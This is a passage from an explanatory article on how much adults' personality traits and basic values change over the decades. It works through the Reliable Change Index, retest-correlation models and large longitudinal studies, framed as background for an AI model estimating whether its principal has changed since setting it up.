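These calculations estimate how many people changed, but they don't identify which ones. To judge one person's scores, psychologists use the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out for psychotherapy patients. It divides the person's change by the typical size of a difference that error alone would produce:

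index = (second score − first score) ÷ (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

The reliable change index divides a person's change in score by the typical error in a difference between two scores. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change. In one worked example, an imaginary patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The typical error is 7.5 × √2 × √(1 − 0.80), or 4.74 points. The patient's 15-point change is 3.16 times that error, so it counts as reliable.

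The smallest change that counts as reliable is 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability) (Evans, 2025, *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*). For this scale, that is 9.3 points, or 1.24 SD.

The cut-off of 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 5% of which lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, explains that even if nobody has changed, about 5% of people will therefore pass the test through error alone. False alarms become more likely with more scales, and the chance that an unchanged person passes on at least one of ten independent scales is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is somewhat lower if the scales overlap, as the ten basic values do. Raising the cut-off to about 2.8 lowers the chance of a false alarm across all ten to about 5%, but the test then misses more real changes.

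Reliability has to be estimated over a short interval. If researchers used a retest after ten years, they would count ten years of real change as error and set the threshold for reliable change too high. Blampied reports that researchers still disagree about which reliability figure to use. Jacobson and Truax used retest reliability, but many later researchers have preferred alpha because it requires only one session.

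A reliable change doesn't have to be large, because the index tests only whether the true change was zero. On a very long questionnaire with a reliability of 0.98, a shift of 0.4 SD would count as reliable, but few people would say that someone who became that much tidier was a different person.

On a short scale, the greater danger is missing a large change. With the reliability of the Dutch value scores, someone's raw score would have to move about 1.9 SD to count as reliable change, since error alone typically produces a difference of almost 1 SD. The supplement to *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (2023) calculates that when a person's true change equals the typical error, the index detects it only 17% of the time. When it does, the measured change is on average about 2.5 times the true one, because only people whose errors exaggerated the change reach the threshold. Their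 next scores will probably fall back, which a researcher could easily mistake for a second change.

Longer questionnaires reduce both problems. In simulations, *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2014) found that shorter tests carried a higher risk of wrong conclusions about individual patients. The paper counts a test of up to 15 items as short. The Dutch study measured each value with one to six items, enough to study a large group but far too few to judge any one person in it.

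Someone who fails the test for reliable change may still have changed. Blampied calls such cases "indeterminate". If an assistant gave its principal a short questionnaire every few years and found no reliable change, it would have learned very little.

### Why stability falls with time and may level off

Retest correlations usually fall as the time between tests grows. If they keep falling towards zero, a person will eventually be no more like their younger self than a stranger is, but some resemblance will last for life if the correlations level off above zero.

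A single retest correlation can't show whether stability keeps falling as the time between tests grows or eventually levels off. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) drew two curves through a set of adult retest correlations that averaged about 0.65. Both fitted the data, but one kept falling to zero and the other levelled off at about 0.55. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to measure the same people at least three times, and preferably many more.

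They then built a mathematical model with three kinds of influence. Chance events, such as a lost job or a bereavement, move people away from their earlier trait levels. People also choose and shape their surroundings to suit themselves, as when a sociable person makes outgoing friends, and these surroundings then reinforce the trait. The third kind of influence stays constant for life, such as genes or an environment that never changes.

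Only the constant influences stop the correlation from falling to zero. They give each person a level to which they tend to return, so a bad decade may raise someone's neuroticism for a while without changing that level. Without these influences, chance events would gradually erase the link between a person's starting level and their later one, and choosing suitable surroundings would only slow that loss.

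Fraley and Roberts compared the model with neuroticism correlations pooled from 124 long-term samples. Correlations between neuroticism at age 1 and at later ages dropped quickly, then levelled off at about 0.2 to 0.3. The model's typical error was 0.19 with all three influences and 0.25 without the constant ones. The comparison stopped at age 30, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens between 30 and 60.

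Other researchers estimate the size of the lasting part directly. *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness* uses one such model, called STARTS, which is short for stable trait, autoregressive trait and state. It splits the differences between people's scores into three parts:

- A lasting part, which is the same at every measurement.
- A slowly changing part, some of which carries over from each year to the next.
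- A passing state, such as a mood, together with measurement error. This part has gone by the next measurement.

Suppose a woman scores high on neuroticism in the year of her divorce. Some of that may be her lifelong level, some may be a strain that takes several years to fade, and some may be a bad night's sleep. If L is the lasting share of the reliable differences and b is the one-year stability of the changing part, true stability after t years is

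L + (1 − L) × bᵗ

As the years pass, bᵗ shrinks towards zero and the correlation settles at L.

Estimates of L differ. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) combined many studies and found that 83% of the reliable variance in personality traits was stable. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, the stable share was 44% to 58%. Schimmack later estimated the lasting share at 64% to 74% for the Big Five, using a German panel that took a short personality test four times between 2005 and 2017. The remaining share had a one-year stability of 0.65 to 0.79.

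The next table shows how the chance that a person has moved more than 1 SD depends on the model. The first column of results uses Conley's yearly stability of 0.98 and no lasting part. The second uses rounded German figures, L = 0.70 and b = 0.75. The third uses L = 0.83 and assumes the changing part has faded within ten years.

| Years apart | No lasting part | 70% lasting | 83% lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
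| 10 | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 30 | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 | 38% | 20% | 9% |

The American data fit neither extreme very well. For neuroticism, the correlation between people's scores fell from about 0.79 after ten years to about 0.72 after 20, whereas it would have held steady if stability levelled off within a decade. Replication Index concludes that the meta-analysis probably overestimated the lasting part, though three measurements are too few to say by how much.

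The same kind of model can show whether a measure looks unstable because people change or because it is unreliable. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to 358 measures of people's appetite for risk in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. Average reliability was 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. The patterns of real change looked similar for both. Someone who compared only the raw correlations would probably have wrongly concluded that people's behaviour in these tasks changes much more than their stated willingness to take risks.

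### Common mistakes

When the retest correlation is 0.8, the formula implies that 43% of people moved more than half an SD, so the correlation doesn't mean that 80% stayed the same. It equals the share of unchanged people only in unusual cases like the imaginary population above, where everyone either stays exactly the same or ends up with a score unrelated to their old one.

Multiplying one year's change by the number of years is just as misleading. The raw Dutch figures seem to show 30% of people moving more than 1 SD in a year, and at that rate everyone would have moved that far within four years. The method fails even with error-free figures. With a true yearly stability of 0.98, the SD of one year's change is 0.2, which multiplied by 30 gives 6 SD over 30 years, more than four times the typical gap between strangers. The formula gives 0.95 SD for the same period, because a person who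 moves up one year may well move down the next.

The last mistake is to apply the odds for one trait or value to the whole person. If each of the nine Dutch values had an independent 9% chance of shifting by more than 1 SD over the twelve years, about 57% of people would shift that much on at least one of them. The real figure is probably lower because the values are linked. Which number to use depends on the instructions. If a principal's standing orders all rest on universalism, only the chance of a shift in universalism matters.

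## How far personality traits change

Personality changes throughout adult life, but slowly. Long-term studies suggest that a 30-year-old has roughly a 10% to 20% chance of changing by more than one standard deviation on a given trait over the next 20 years, not counting changes that most people share. Between ages 16 and 66, the chance is nearer 40%.

### The end of "set like plaster"

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, made it hard to defend the view that most people's character is fixed by the age of 30. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, wrote in 1890 that by that age it has "set like plaster", and many psychologists held some version of that view for the next hundred years.

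Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, studied rank-order stability by collecting 3,217 retest correlations from 152 long-term studies and adjusting them to a common gap of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. The correlation kept rising for another 20 years after age 30, which it should not have done if character were set by then.

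By the formula in the previous section, a correlation of 0.64 means that 24% of people move more than 1 SD in under seven years, and 0.74 means that 17% do. These correlations include measurement error, which makes both percentages too high. Ferguson (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Normal and Disordered Personality Across the Life Span*, found that such error significantly lowers stability figures.

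In the other meta-analysis, *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course*, Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006) pooled 92 samples to measure how average trait levels change with age. They found that people become more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more socially dominant (the assertive side of extraversion), especially between 20 and 40. Openness and social vitality, the other side of extraversion, rise in adolescence and fall in old age. Agreeableness changed only in old age. Four of the six kinds of trait they examined changed significantly in middle and old age.

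As adults age, they generally get better at working, coping and getting along with others, which psychologists call maturation. Traits typically changed by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation per decade. Added together, these changes suggest that conscientiousness and emotional stability rise by about one standard deviation between the ages of 20 and 70, though few of the studies lasted longer than ten years.

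*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a newer meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, covers studies published since 2005. It pooled 189 samples (178,503 people) for rank-order stability and 276 samples (242,542 people) for mean-level change. Stability again rose through early life but levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of any increase after 25. So James was wrong that character stops changing at 30, though 30 is close to the age at which it stops becoming more stable.

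Bleidorn and colleagues found that average changes over the life span were slightly smaller than the 2006 estimates, except for emotional stability, whose rise was larger and more consistent. They also found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones, so someone's tidiness is probably a little easier to change than their conscientiousness as a whole.

The early plateau makes estimates easier. If stability hardly depends on age after 25, a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old have similar odds of changing over the next ten years, so one set of figures can cover both. During the plateau, people still change rank relative to one another, at a steady rate.

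### Whether stability falls again after 50

Several earlier studies found that stability rises until midlife and then declines, but others, including one with improved methods, did not. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) looked for this decline in two national panels, one of 15,465 Australians and one of 21,777 Germans. Each panel measured personality four times, so the researchers could compare people over gaps of 4, 8 and 12 years.

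In Australia, stability clearly fell after 50, whichever gap between surveys was used. The German results were more mixed but generally followed the same pattern. Changes in health accounted for the decline. That may explain part of the disagreement, because an analysis that leaves out everyone who missed a later survey will tend to leave out people who became ill, and so may miss the decline.

If this is right, old age changes personality mainly through the illnesses that come with it, and a healthy 75-year-old's personality may be about as stable as it was at 45. An assistant would then have most reason to expect personality change when a principal's health is failing, which is also when illness is most likely to impair their judgement.

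### How far the average person moves between 15 and 90

One of the newest studies of average change, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), covers ages 15 to 90. It combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people in all. No panel had followed anyone across that whole age range, so the researchers built a model that estimates an average for each year of age and separates the effects of age from those of birth year and survey year. They also corrected the trait scores for unreliability.

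They calculated two kinds of change from these averages. Net change is the difference between the average at 15 and the average at 90. Cumulative change adds up the size of every yearly rise and fall. If a trait rose by 0.5 SD until age 40 and then fell by 0.5 SD, its net change would be zero and its cumulative change would be 1 SD.

| Trait | Net change, 15 to 90 | Cumulative change, 15 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
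| Extraversion | −0.78 SD | 1.29 SD |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 SD | 1.48 SD |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 SD | 1.91 SD |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 SD | 1.43 SD |
| Openness | −0.54 SD | 1.58 SD |

Net change is more relevant to an assistant, which has to compare its principal now with the person who set it up. The average net change over 75 years is less than 1 SD for every trait. Between ages 30 and 60, it is probably even smaller for most traits.

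Sampling error also inflates cumulative change, because the measure counts every fluctuation in the yearly averages as change. For a trait that never changed, independent errors of just 0.01 SD in each average would add up to about 0.8 SD of apparent change over 75 years. Errors at neighbouring ages are probably similar, which would reduce the total. But with only the four American panels, which have little data at some ages, the cumulative figures for the Big Five were roughly two to three times as large.

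The paper's title refers to a survey in which 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 11 (a lot), the five traits scored from 4.6 for extraversion to 5.9 for conscientiousness, and all were among the seven lowest-rated characteristics. Respondents expected much more change in income, health and life satisfaction.

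The panel data only partly supported the public's views. Health problems and physical limitations changed far more than personality. But for any given personality trait, only two to four of the 27 other characteristics the researchers tracked had a significantly larger net change, and none had a significantly larger cumulative change than conscientiousness. Self-esteem, which the public thought was about average in changeability, had a net change of only 0.22 SD.

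People's ratings still correlated fairly well with net change (0.59). The survey shows that people rank personality too low among the things that change. It doesn't show that they underestimate personality change in absolute terms, because a rating of 5 out of 11 can't be converted into standard deviations. Someone who ranks personality too low may plan carefully for changes in income or health when setting up an assistant, but make no plans for changes in their personality.

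### Do people really become more conscientious after 30?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack has criticised the evidence for average change, particularly the 2006 finding that conscientiousness rises by about half an SD between 30 and 70. He searched its sources for studies of conscientiousness whose participants were at least 30 at the start. He found 19, with 5,144 people in total, and several had published no averages.

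The largest of the 19 studies followed 2,274 people, 44% of the total, for nine years from an average age of about 41 and found no increase. A rise of half an SD over 40 years is about 0.12 SD per decade, or 0.11 SD over nine years. A small study would miss a rise of that size. But if the retest correlation was about 0.8, sampling error in this study's average change would have been around 0.013 SD, so the rise should have been easy to detect.

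Schimmack also reports that he couldn't find the predicted pattern in newer panels, including the German one he analyzed in *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019). Wright and colleagues combined eight panels, including that one and the main American one he used, and found that conscientiousness rose by 0.48 SD, measured from age 15. If most of the rise comes before 30, the two findings are compatible, and an adult principal should expect little or no further drift. On present evidence, it would be unwise to assume that someone will be noticeably more conscientious at 60 than at 30 just because they are older.

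This dispute has a limited effect on individual odds, because who crosses the 1 SD threshold depends mainly on how much people differ in their change, and a drift of 0.12 SD per decade is small compared with those differences.

### How many people change

Some studies use the Reliable Change Index to count the people whose scores changed by more than measurement error can explain. Damian and colleagues summarise two that followed people from around the end of adolescence. Robins and colleagues (2001) found that over four years, 73% of people showed no reliable change in neuroticism and 91% showed none in openness. Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2001) found that over eight years, 72% to 84% showed none, depending on the trait.

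Error alone would lead 5% of people to pass the test for change. The share who passed was only slightly higher for openness, at 9%, but much higher for neuroticism, at 27%.

The count of how many people change over the longest period comes from Project Talent, a study of American high-school students that began in 1960. Damian and colleagues compared 1,795 participants' answers at about age 16 with their answers 50 years later. The average retest correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. On a typical trait, about 40% of people had changed by more than measurement error would likely explain.

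| Scale | Corrected stability | Average change (SD) | Fell reliably | Rose reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature personality | 0.43 | +1.64 | 2% | 59% |
| Social sensitivity | 0.35 | +1.12 | 6% | 51% |
| Calmness | 0.32 | +1.07 | 3% | 42% |
| Tidiness | 0.36 | +0.73 | 10% | 38% |
| Self-confidence | 0.28 | +0.67 | 10% | 37% |
| Leadership | 0.32 | +0.48 | 4% | 17% |
| Sociability | 0.29 | +0.33 | 12% | 21% |
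| Culture | 0.41 | +0.08 | 13% | 18% |
| Vigor | 0.22 | 0.00 | 17% | 15% |
| Impulsiveness | 0.13 | −0.17 | 16% | 11% |

"Mature personality" here means getting work done and accepting responsibility, so it belongs with conscientiousness. "Culture" means a taste for refined and beautiful things and belongs with openness.

Vigor most clearly shows how a steady average can hide individual change. Its average didn't move in the 50 years from age 16 to 66, but about a third of people changed reliably, with almost equal numbers rising and falling. For mature personality, most of the change was in the same direction, with 59% of people rising and only 2% falling.

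The follow-up used a shorter questionnaire, with five items per scale, which affects some of the averages. After the researchers adjusted for this, the rise in sociability disappeared, the rise in mature personality shrank to 1.34 SD, and the rise in culture grew to 0.46 SD. The average size of the changes across all ten scales stayed the same.

These results also let us check the formula from the previous section. Using the average correlation of 0.23, a typical reliability of 0.78 and each scale's own average change, it predicts that 38% of people would show reliable change on a typical scale, and the actual figure was 40%. The prediction is within a few percentage points for most scales, but about 12 points too high for leadership and 11 too low for self-confidence and tidiness. The assumption of a bell curve seems good enough for changes of this size, though this doesn't prove that it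 works for the rare, enormous ones.

Of the people studied, 97.9% had changed reliably on at least one of the ten scales, 58.9% on four or more, and 0.2% on all ten. A high first figure is expected with ten scales. If changes on the scales were independent, the shares in the table would put it at 99.5%, and error alone would put it at about 40%. Because nearly everybody changed on at least one trait, an assistant can't use that measure to identify which principals have become different people.

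The correlation between a person's ranking of the ten traits at 16 and at 66 averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.69 to 0.98. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about 12% of people had a profile at 66 that correlated negatively with their profile at 16, compared with about 22% expected if profiles were paired at random. A complete reordering of traits seems to be uncommon even over 50 years, though the second threshold set out earlier concerns values rather than traits.

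### Why Project Talent overstates adult change

The students were about 16 at the start, so the 50 years include the period when personality is least stable. A principal who sets up an assistant at age 30 is already past that period.

A rough calculation shows that a low correlation from adolescence to retirement is compatible with a fairly stable adulthood. If change simply accumulates, and we assume that true stability between 30 and 66 is 0.75, then stability between 16 and 30 would have to be about 0.41 to produce 0.31 over the full 50 years. The chance of moving more than 1 SD would then be 16% after 30, compared with 39% over the whole period. These percentages exclude any shift in the average.

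Studies of personality profiles support the same conclusion. Damian and colleagues cite a study of 74 people whose profiles at 20 and 35 correlated at only 0.37 on average, the same as in Project Talent over 50 years. Among 805 pairs of twins, mostly in their late thirties and forties, the average correlation over five years was 0.86, and it was still 0.76 after the researchers removed the resemblance due to people having roughly similar profiles. The shorter interval, five years rather than 15, explains some of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

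Data from Project Talent also provided a test of Fraley and Roberts's mathematical model, which predicted that correlations from adolescence onwards would level off at about 0.20. The observed average was close, at 0.23, but the model was much less accurate for individual traits. It predicted the lowest long-run stability for openness (0.18) and the highest for conscientiousness (0.36). In the data, culture had the highest raw correlation (0.34), while the three scales related to conscientiousness averaged 0.19. Predictions about particular traits over such long periods therefore deserve less trust than predictions about the average.

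### Some people change more than others

*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 long-term studies and 230,492 people, examined how much trait change varies from person to person. The differences were significant for every trait and at every age, so people do not all mature along the same path. They were largest for neuroticism and smallest for openness and agreeableness, which fits the four-year results above.

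People differed most in how their personality traits changed during childhood, and these differences shrank during young adulthood. They were smallest somewhere between ages 30 and 75, depending on the trait. They were also larger in longer studies. This counts against the strongest version of the idea that people always return to a fixed level, because the differences would then stop growing after a few years.

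Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Are Some People More Consistent?*, found that some people's trait profiles are consistently steadier than others'. A 10% chance of a large change is therefore an average over people whose chances may be much lower or higher. Later evidence on life events and therapy helps distinguish some of these people from one another.

### The study that found no stability

One study seems to contradict this. According to Damian and colleagues, Harris and colleagues (2016) followed 174 people from age 14 to 77 and found no significant stability. Teachers had rated the pupils on six characteristics, such as perseverance and stability of moods. At 77, the participants rated themselves on the same six, and so did someone who knew them well. The teachers' ratings had correlations of −0.05 to 0.12 with the self-ratings and −0.14 to 0.12 with the ratings by people who knew the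 participants well.

Harris and colleagues suggested that 63 years may be long enough to erase the resemblance. Damian and colleagues offer two other explanations. Each characteristic was measured with a single item, which is unreliable, and a different person did the rating at each date.

The change of rater could account for much of the result. Suppose a teacher's rating of a pupil and the pupil's own rating would have correlated at 0.3 if both had filled in the form on the same day. Then even with a true stability of 0.31, as in Project Talent, the correlation after 63 years would be only about 0.09. In a sample of 174 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study could easily have missed a real but modest stability.

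However, some resemblance can remain even when the rater changes. In another study, 799 people whose teachers had described them in elementary school described themselves 40 years later, and the average correlation was about 0.20. The 63-year study is weak evidence that personality is completely remade over a lifetime, and better supports the narrower conclusion that a teacher's opinion of a 14-year-old predicts very little about that person at 77.

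### Self-reports and Western samples

Nearly all the other figures rest on people's descriptions of themselves, which can mislead in either direction. A woman of 66 who calls herself tidy may be comparing herself with other women of 66, which would hide any change her whole generation had gone through. A man who has always thought of himself as calm may keep ticking "calm" long after his family would disagree, so he would seem to have changed less than he has.

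People might also report that they have matured because they expect to mature. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* provides some evidence against this. College students described themselves four times in two and a half years, and their average scores didn't change, although their rankings relative to one another became more stable from one survey to the next. Such expectations may have a stronger effect over decades, though.

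Ratings by friends or relatives would avoid some of these problems, as long as the same kind of person does the rating both times. An assistant that kept its own record of its user's behavior could avoid more of them, but no long study has had such a record.

The objection that the samples are Western has no good answer yet. All eight panels in the 2026 study come from rich Western democracies, and Wright and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such countries. In Project Talent, 93% of participants were white. People may well mature at different ages or in different ways where work, marriage and family life follow another timetable, but these data can't show how large the differences are.

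### Stability figures for different ages and intervals

The table below lists the most useful figures for estimating how likely one person is to change. An asterisk marks corrections that assume a reliability of 0.80, roughly that of the long Project Talent questionnaire when people took it twice in two weeks. The last column gives the chance of moving more than 1 SD on one trait, in either direction, if the group's average doesn't change.

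| Starting age | Years apart | Raw correlation | Corrected | Moved more than 1 SD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 39% | Damian and colleagues |
| College years | 6.7 | 0.54 | 0.68* | 21% | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| First-year medical students | 6 | 0.56 | 0.70* | 20% | *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* |
| 30 | 6.7 | 0.64 | 0.80* | 11% | Roberts and DelVecchio |
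| 50 to 70 | 6.7 | 0.74 | 0.93* | 1% | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Adults, United States (neuroticism) | 10 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 2% | Replication Index |
| Adults, United States (neuroticism) | 20 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 9% | Replication Index |
| Adults, Germany | 12 | | 0.71 | 19% | Replication Index |

The German figure comes from the previous section's rounded model, in which 70% of the reliable differences between people last for life. The same panel's corrected stability over a single year was above 0.9.

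The American and German rows give quite different odds for what sounds like the same question. In the German model, people reach their full distance from their starting point within several years and then stay about that far away, while in the American data they change less at first but keep drifting. For a principal who is already an adult, it makes sense to calculate the odds both ways and treat the results as a range.

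Average scores don't always stay stable, especially among young people in a demanding setting such as medical school. Only 244 of the medical students had scores in both the first and the sixth year, but their agreeableness rose by 0.72 SD, more than three times the net change that Wright and colleagues found between ages 15 and 90. Their conscientiousness fell by 0.25 SD, against the usual direction. Where there is good reason to expect such a shift, the version of the formula that includes the average change estimates the odds better than the last column does. For Project Talent, it raises the chance from 39% to nearly half, with most of the extra people moving towards maturity.

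## How far basic values change, and whether the change lasts

Most adults' basic values change slowly, at about the same pace as their personality traits. In a 12-year Dutch study, roughly one person in ten moved by more than one standard deviation on a typical value, and about one in twenty ended up ranking their values in an order that tended to reverse their old one. Values change fastest before the mid-thirties. Researchers disagree about whether later changes build up over the decades or people mostly fluctuate around a level they reached when young.

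### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,599 people seven times between 2008 and 2020. They used items from an older questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach and sorted them into nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition.

Self-direction had the highest rank-order stability over the 12 years (0.48) and power the lowest (0.38). This difference probably reflects how reliably the study measured each value, not that people change their minds about status more readily than about independence. The study measured power with a single item, "social recognition", and people's answers to it correlated at only 0.45 after one year, compared with 0.56 for self-direction. After correction for this unreliability, the two values are almost equally stable, at about 0.84 and 0.85.

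Age made more difference than the choice of value.

| Generation | Average age in 2008 | People | Rank-order stability | Moved more than 1 SD on one value | Average profile stability | Lowest quarter below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 21 | 106 | 0.34 | 24% | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Generation X | 37 | 343 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 54 | 865 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
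| Silent generation | 68 | 285 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Everyone | 50 | 1,599 | 0.44 | 9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The percentages use the same correction and formula as the earlier worked example and leave out any shift in a generation's average. They also assume that all four generations answered equally reliably, which is doubtful for the oldest, so their 16% may be too high. Although the figure for Millennials is based on only 106 people, someone who sets up an assistant at 21 is clearly much more likely to have different values 12 years later than someone who does so at 54.

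In the youngest generation, benevolence, achievement and self-direction were the least stable values, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.43 for stimulation and 0.42 for conformity. In a group this small, a single correlation can easily be off by 0.1 or more, so the ranking of the values by stability is less certain than the finding that their average stability was low.

### How many people's rankings stopped resembling the old ones

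One threshold for a changed principal is a value ranking that no longer resembles the old one. Between 2008 and 2020, profile stability averaged 0.61, with a median of 0.70. A quarter of people scored above 0.84 and a quarter below 0.47. The lowest score was −0.97, from someone whose ranking had almost completely reversed.

These figures suggest that about 5% of people score below zero. That estimate uses a skewed curve that matches the average, the spread and the lowest quarter of the scores, and the same method gives about 10% for Millennials. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put the first estimate at 3%, but the real scores have a long tail at the low end.

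Measurement error keeps these scores down, so even a person whose values had not changed at all would score well below 1. The Dutch data contain three sources of variance that show by how much:

- Nearly everyone cares more about some values, such as benevolence, than about others, such as power (a variance of about 0.28).
- People differ lastingly in how much each value matters to them (about 0.26).
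- Error adds about 0.21, if reliability is 0.55.

Strangers share only the common preferences, so their profiles should correlate at about 0.28 ÷ 0.75, or 0.37. Someone whose values never changed would also share with their younger self their lasting differences from other people, so the expected correlation is about 0.72. The observed average of 0.61 is about two-thirds of the way from 0.37 to 0.72.

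By the same skewed curve, nearly a fifth of people scored below 0.37, so their old ranking predicted their new one no better than an average stranger's would have. Some of them had probably changed little but answered on two unrepresentative days. But three-quarters of the original panel is missing from the analysis, and people whose lives and values changed drastically may be over-represented among the missing. The true share with a reversed ranking could therefore be above or below 5%.

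In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) measured values three times, four years apart, in 270 people aged 20 to 28. Over the first four years, three-quarters of them had a profile correlation above 0.45, and over the next four, three-quarters were above 0.61. Rank-order stability also rose, from 0.69 to 0.77. These increases suggest that values become steadier during the twenties. The figures are much higher than the Dutch ones, perhaps because the interval was shorter and the questionnaire better.

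### Which way values usually move

Young adults tend to become less interested in excitement and more interested in safety and in other people. The next table converts the trends Leijen and colleagues estimated into changes over 12 years, in standard deviations of the lasting differences between people. The figures are for women without higher education, the model's baseline group; men and graduates differed only slightly.

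| Value | Millennials | Generation X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Universalism | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Self-direction | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Benevolence | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Power | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Stimulation | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Achievement, conformity and hedonism didn't change significantly in any generation.

Among young adults, these shared shifts make large individual changes more likely. Without the average fall in stimulation, about 17% of Millennials would have moved more than 1 SD on that value. With it, the figure is about 36%, and nearly all of them came to care less about excitement. An assistant set up by a thrill-seeking 21-year-old should expect that user to become somewhat less thrill-seeking over time.

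Smallenbroek and colleagues analyzed two German panels that cover longer periods. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathizers, most of them highly educated, for 18 years from an average age of 28. The other surveyed 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, from an average age of 21 to 45, but only 22% of them gave answers that spanned the whole period. Both questionnaires were too short to score single values well, so the researchers used the four broad groups of values.

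Between ages 21 and 45, people in the general population without higher education came to rate openness to change and self-enhancement about 0.7 SD lower. Their conservation rose by nearly 0.6 SD and their self-transcendence by 0.3 SD. Most of this change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and the trends had largely levelled off by the late forties. The activists' values changed less. Their conservation rose by about 0.4 SD, and their openness to change dipped in their thirties but returned to its starting level by 46.

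The general German survey measured conservation with two goals, a happy partnership and having children. Both goals fell in the conservation part of the circle when the researchers gave 1,027 people this questionnaire together with Schwartz's own. But people can be expected to attach more importance to children in the decade when many of them become parents, so the rise in conservation doesn't show that they also came to value social order or tradition more. The activists' questionnaire asked about those directly, and the activists' rise was smaller.

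Using only four broad groups of values can also hide changes within a group. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports research in which more specific values were far more informative about a person's stage of life than broad ones.

### Where the studies disagree

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel as Leijen and colleagues but included everyone between 25 and 70 who had answered at least once, which gave them 10,860 people instead of 1,599. They stopped in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. On average, universalism rose by 0.21 SD per decade and hedonism by 0.08 SD, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.15 SD.

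In both analyses, stimulation fell and younger people changed most. The results differed for hedonism, which was flat in the smaller sample, and for self-direction, which rose among younger people in that sample but didn't change in the larger one. Part of the difference may come from which words the researchers counted towards each value. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" towards self-direction and "wisdom" towards universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse.

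In the larger sample, benevolence and conformity rose among people in their thirties but fell among those around 60. This goes against the common view that people simply become more dutiful and more devoted to others as they age.

The two teams also disagree about the gap between young and old, which Leijen and colleagues attribute mostly to generation and Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute mostly to age. Age is survey year minus birth year, so no statistical model can separate the effects of the three without an assumption, and 11 or 12 years of data are consistent with many different assumptions.

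New Zealand seems to be the exception to the general pattern. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 people there aged 25 to 75 over three years. They found that value priorities were highly stable, except that the stability of conservation among women peaked at 50 and then declined. Older people cared more than younger ones about conservation and self-transcendence, as they do elsewhere. But according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, individuals' ratings of all four broad groups of values fell during the three years.

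The four values can't all fall in relative importance at once. The New Zealand analysis used raw ratings rather than scores centred on each person's average, so the declines may only mean that people began giving slightly lower ratings overall. If so, the apparent fall in conservation doesn't contradict the rise found in Germany.

The findings on power are harder to reconcile. Power became more important to Vecchione and colleagues' participants in their twenties but less important to Dutch Millennials. The whole difference may be due to the Dutch measure, which covered only social recognition, a small part of what Schwartz means by power. For now, it would be unwise to predict whether a young principal's interest in power will rise or fall.

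### Opposed values move apart

Schwartz's circle describes how values fit together at one moment. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, asked whether changes in values follow the same pattern. In their largest study of young people, 811 high-school students in and around Germany answered a values questionnaire at the beginning and end of a school year. For each of the ten values, the researchers subtracted each student's first score from the second, then checked which changes tended to occur together.

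When they plotted the results, the changes formed almost the same circle. Students who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about the values opposite it. Only two pairs of neighbours had swapped places, achievement with power and universalism with benevolence. Two groups of British students, tested three months and a year apart, gave similar but messier results. In one of them, stimulation was separated from hedonism, its neighbour in the theory.

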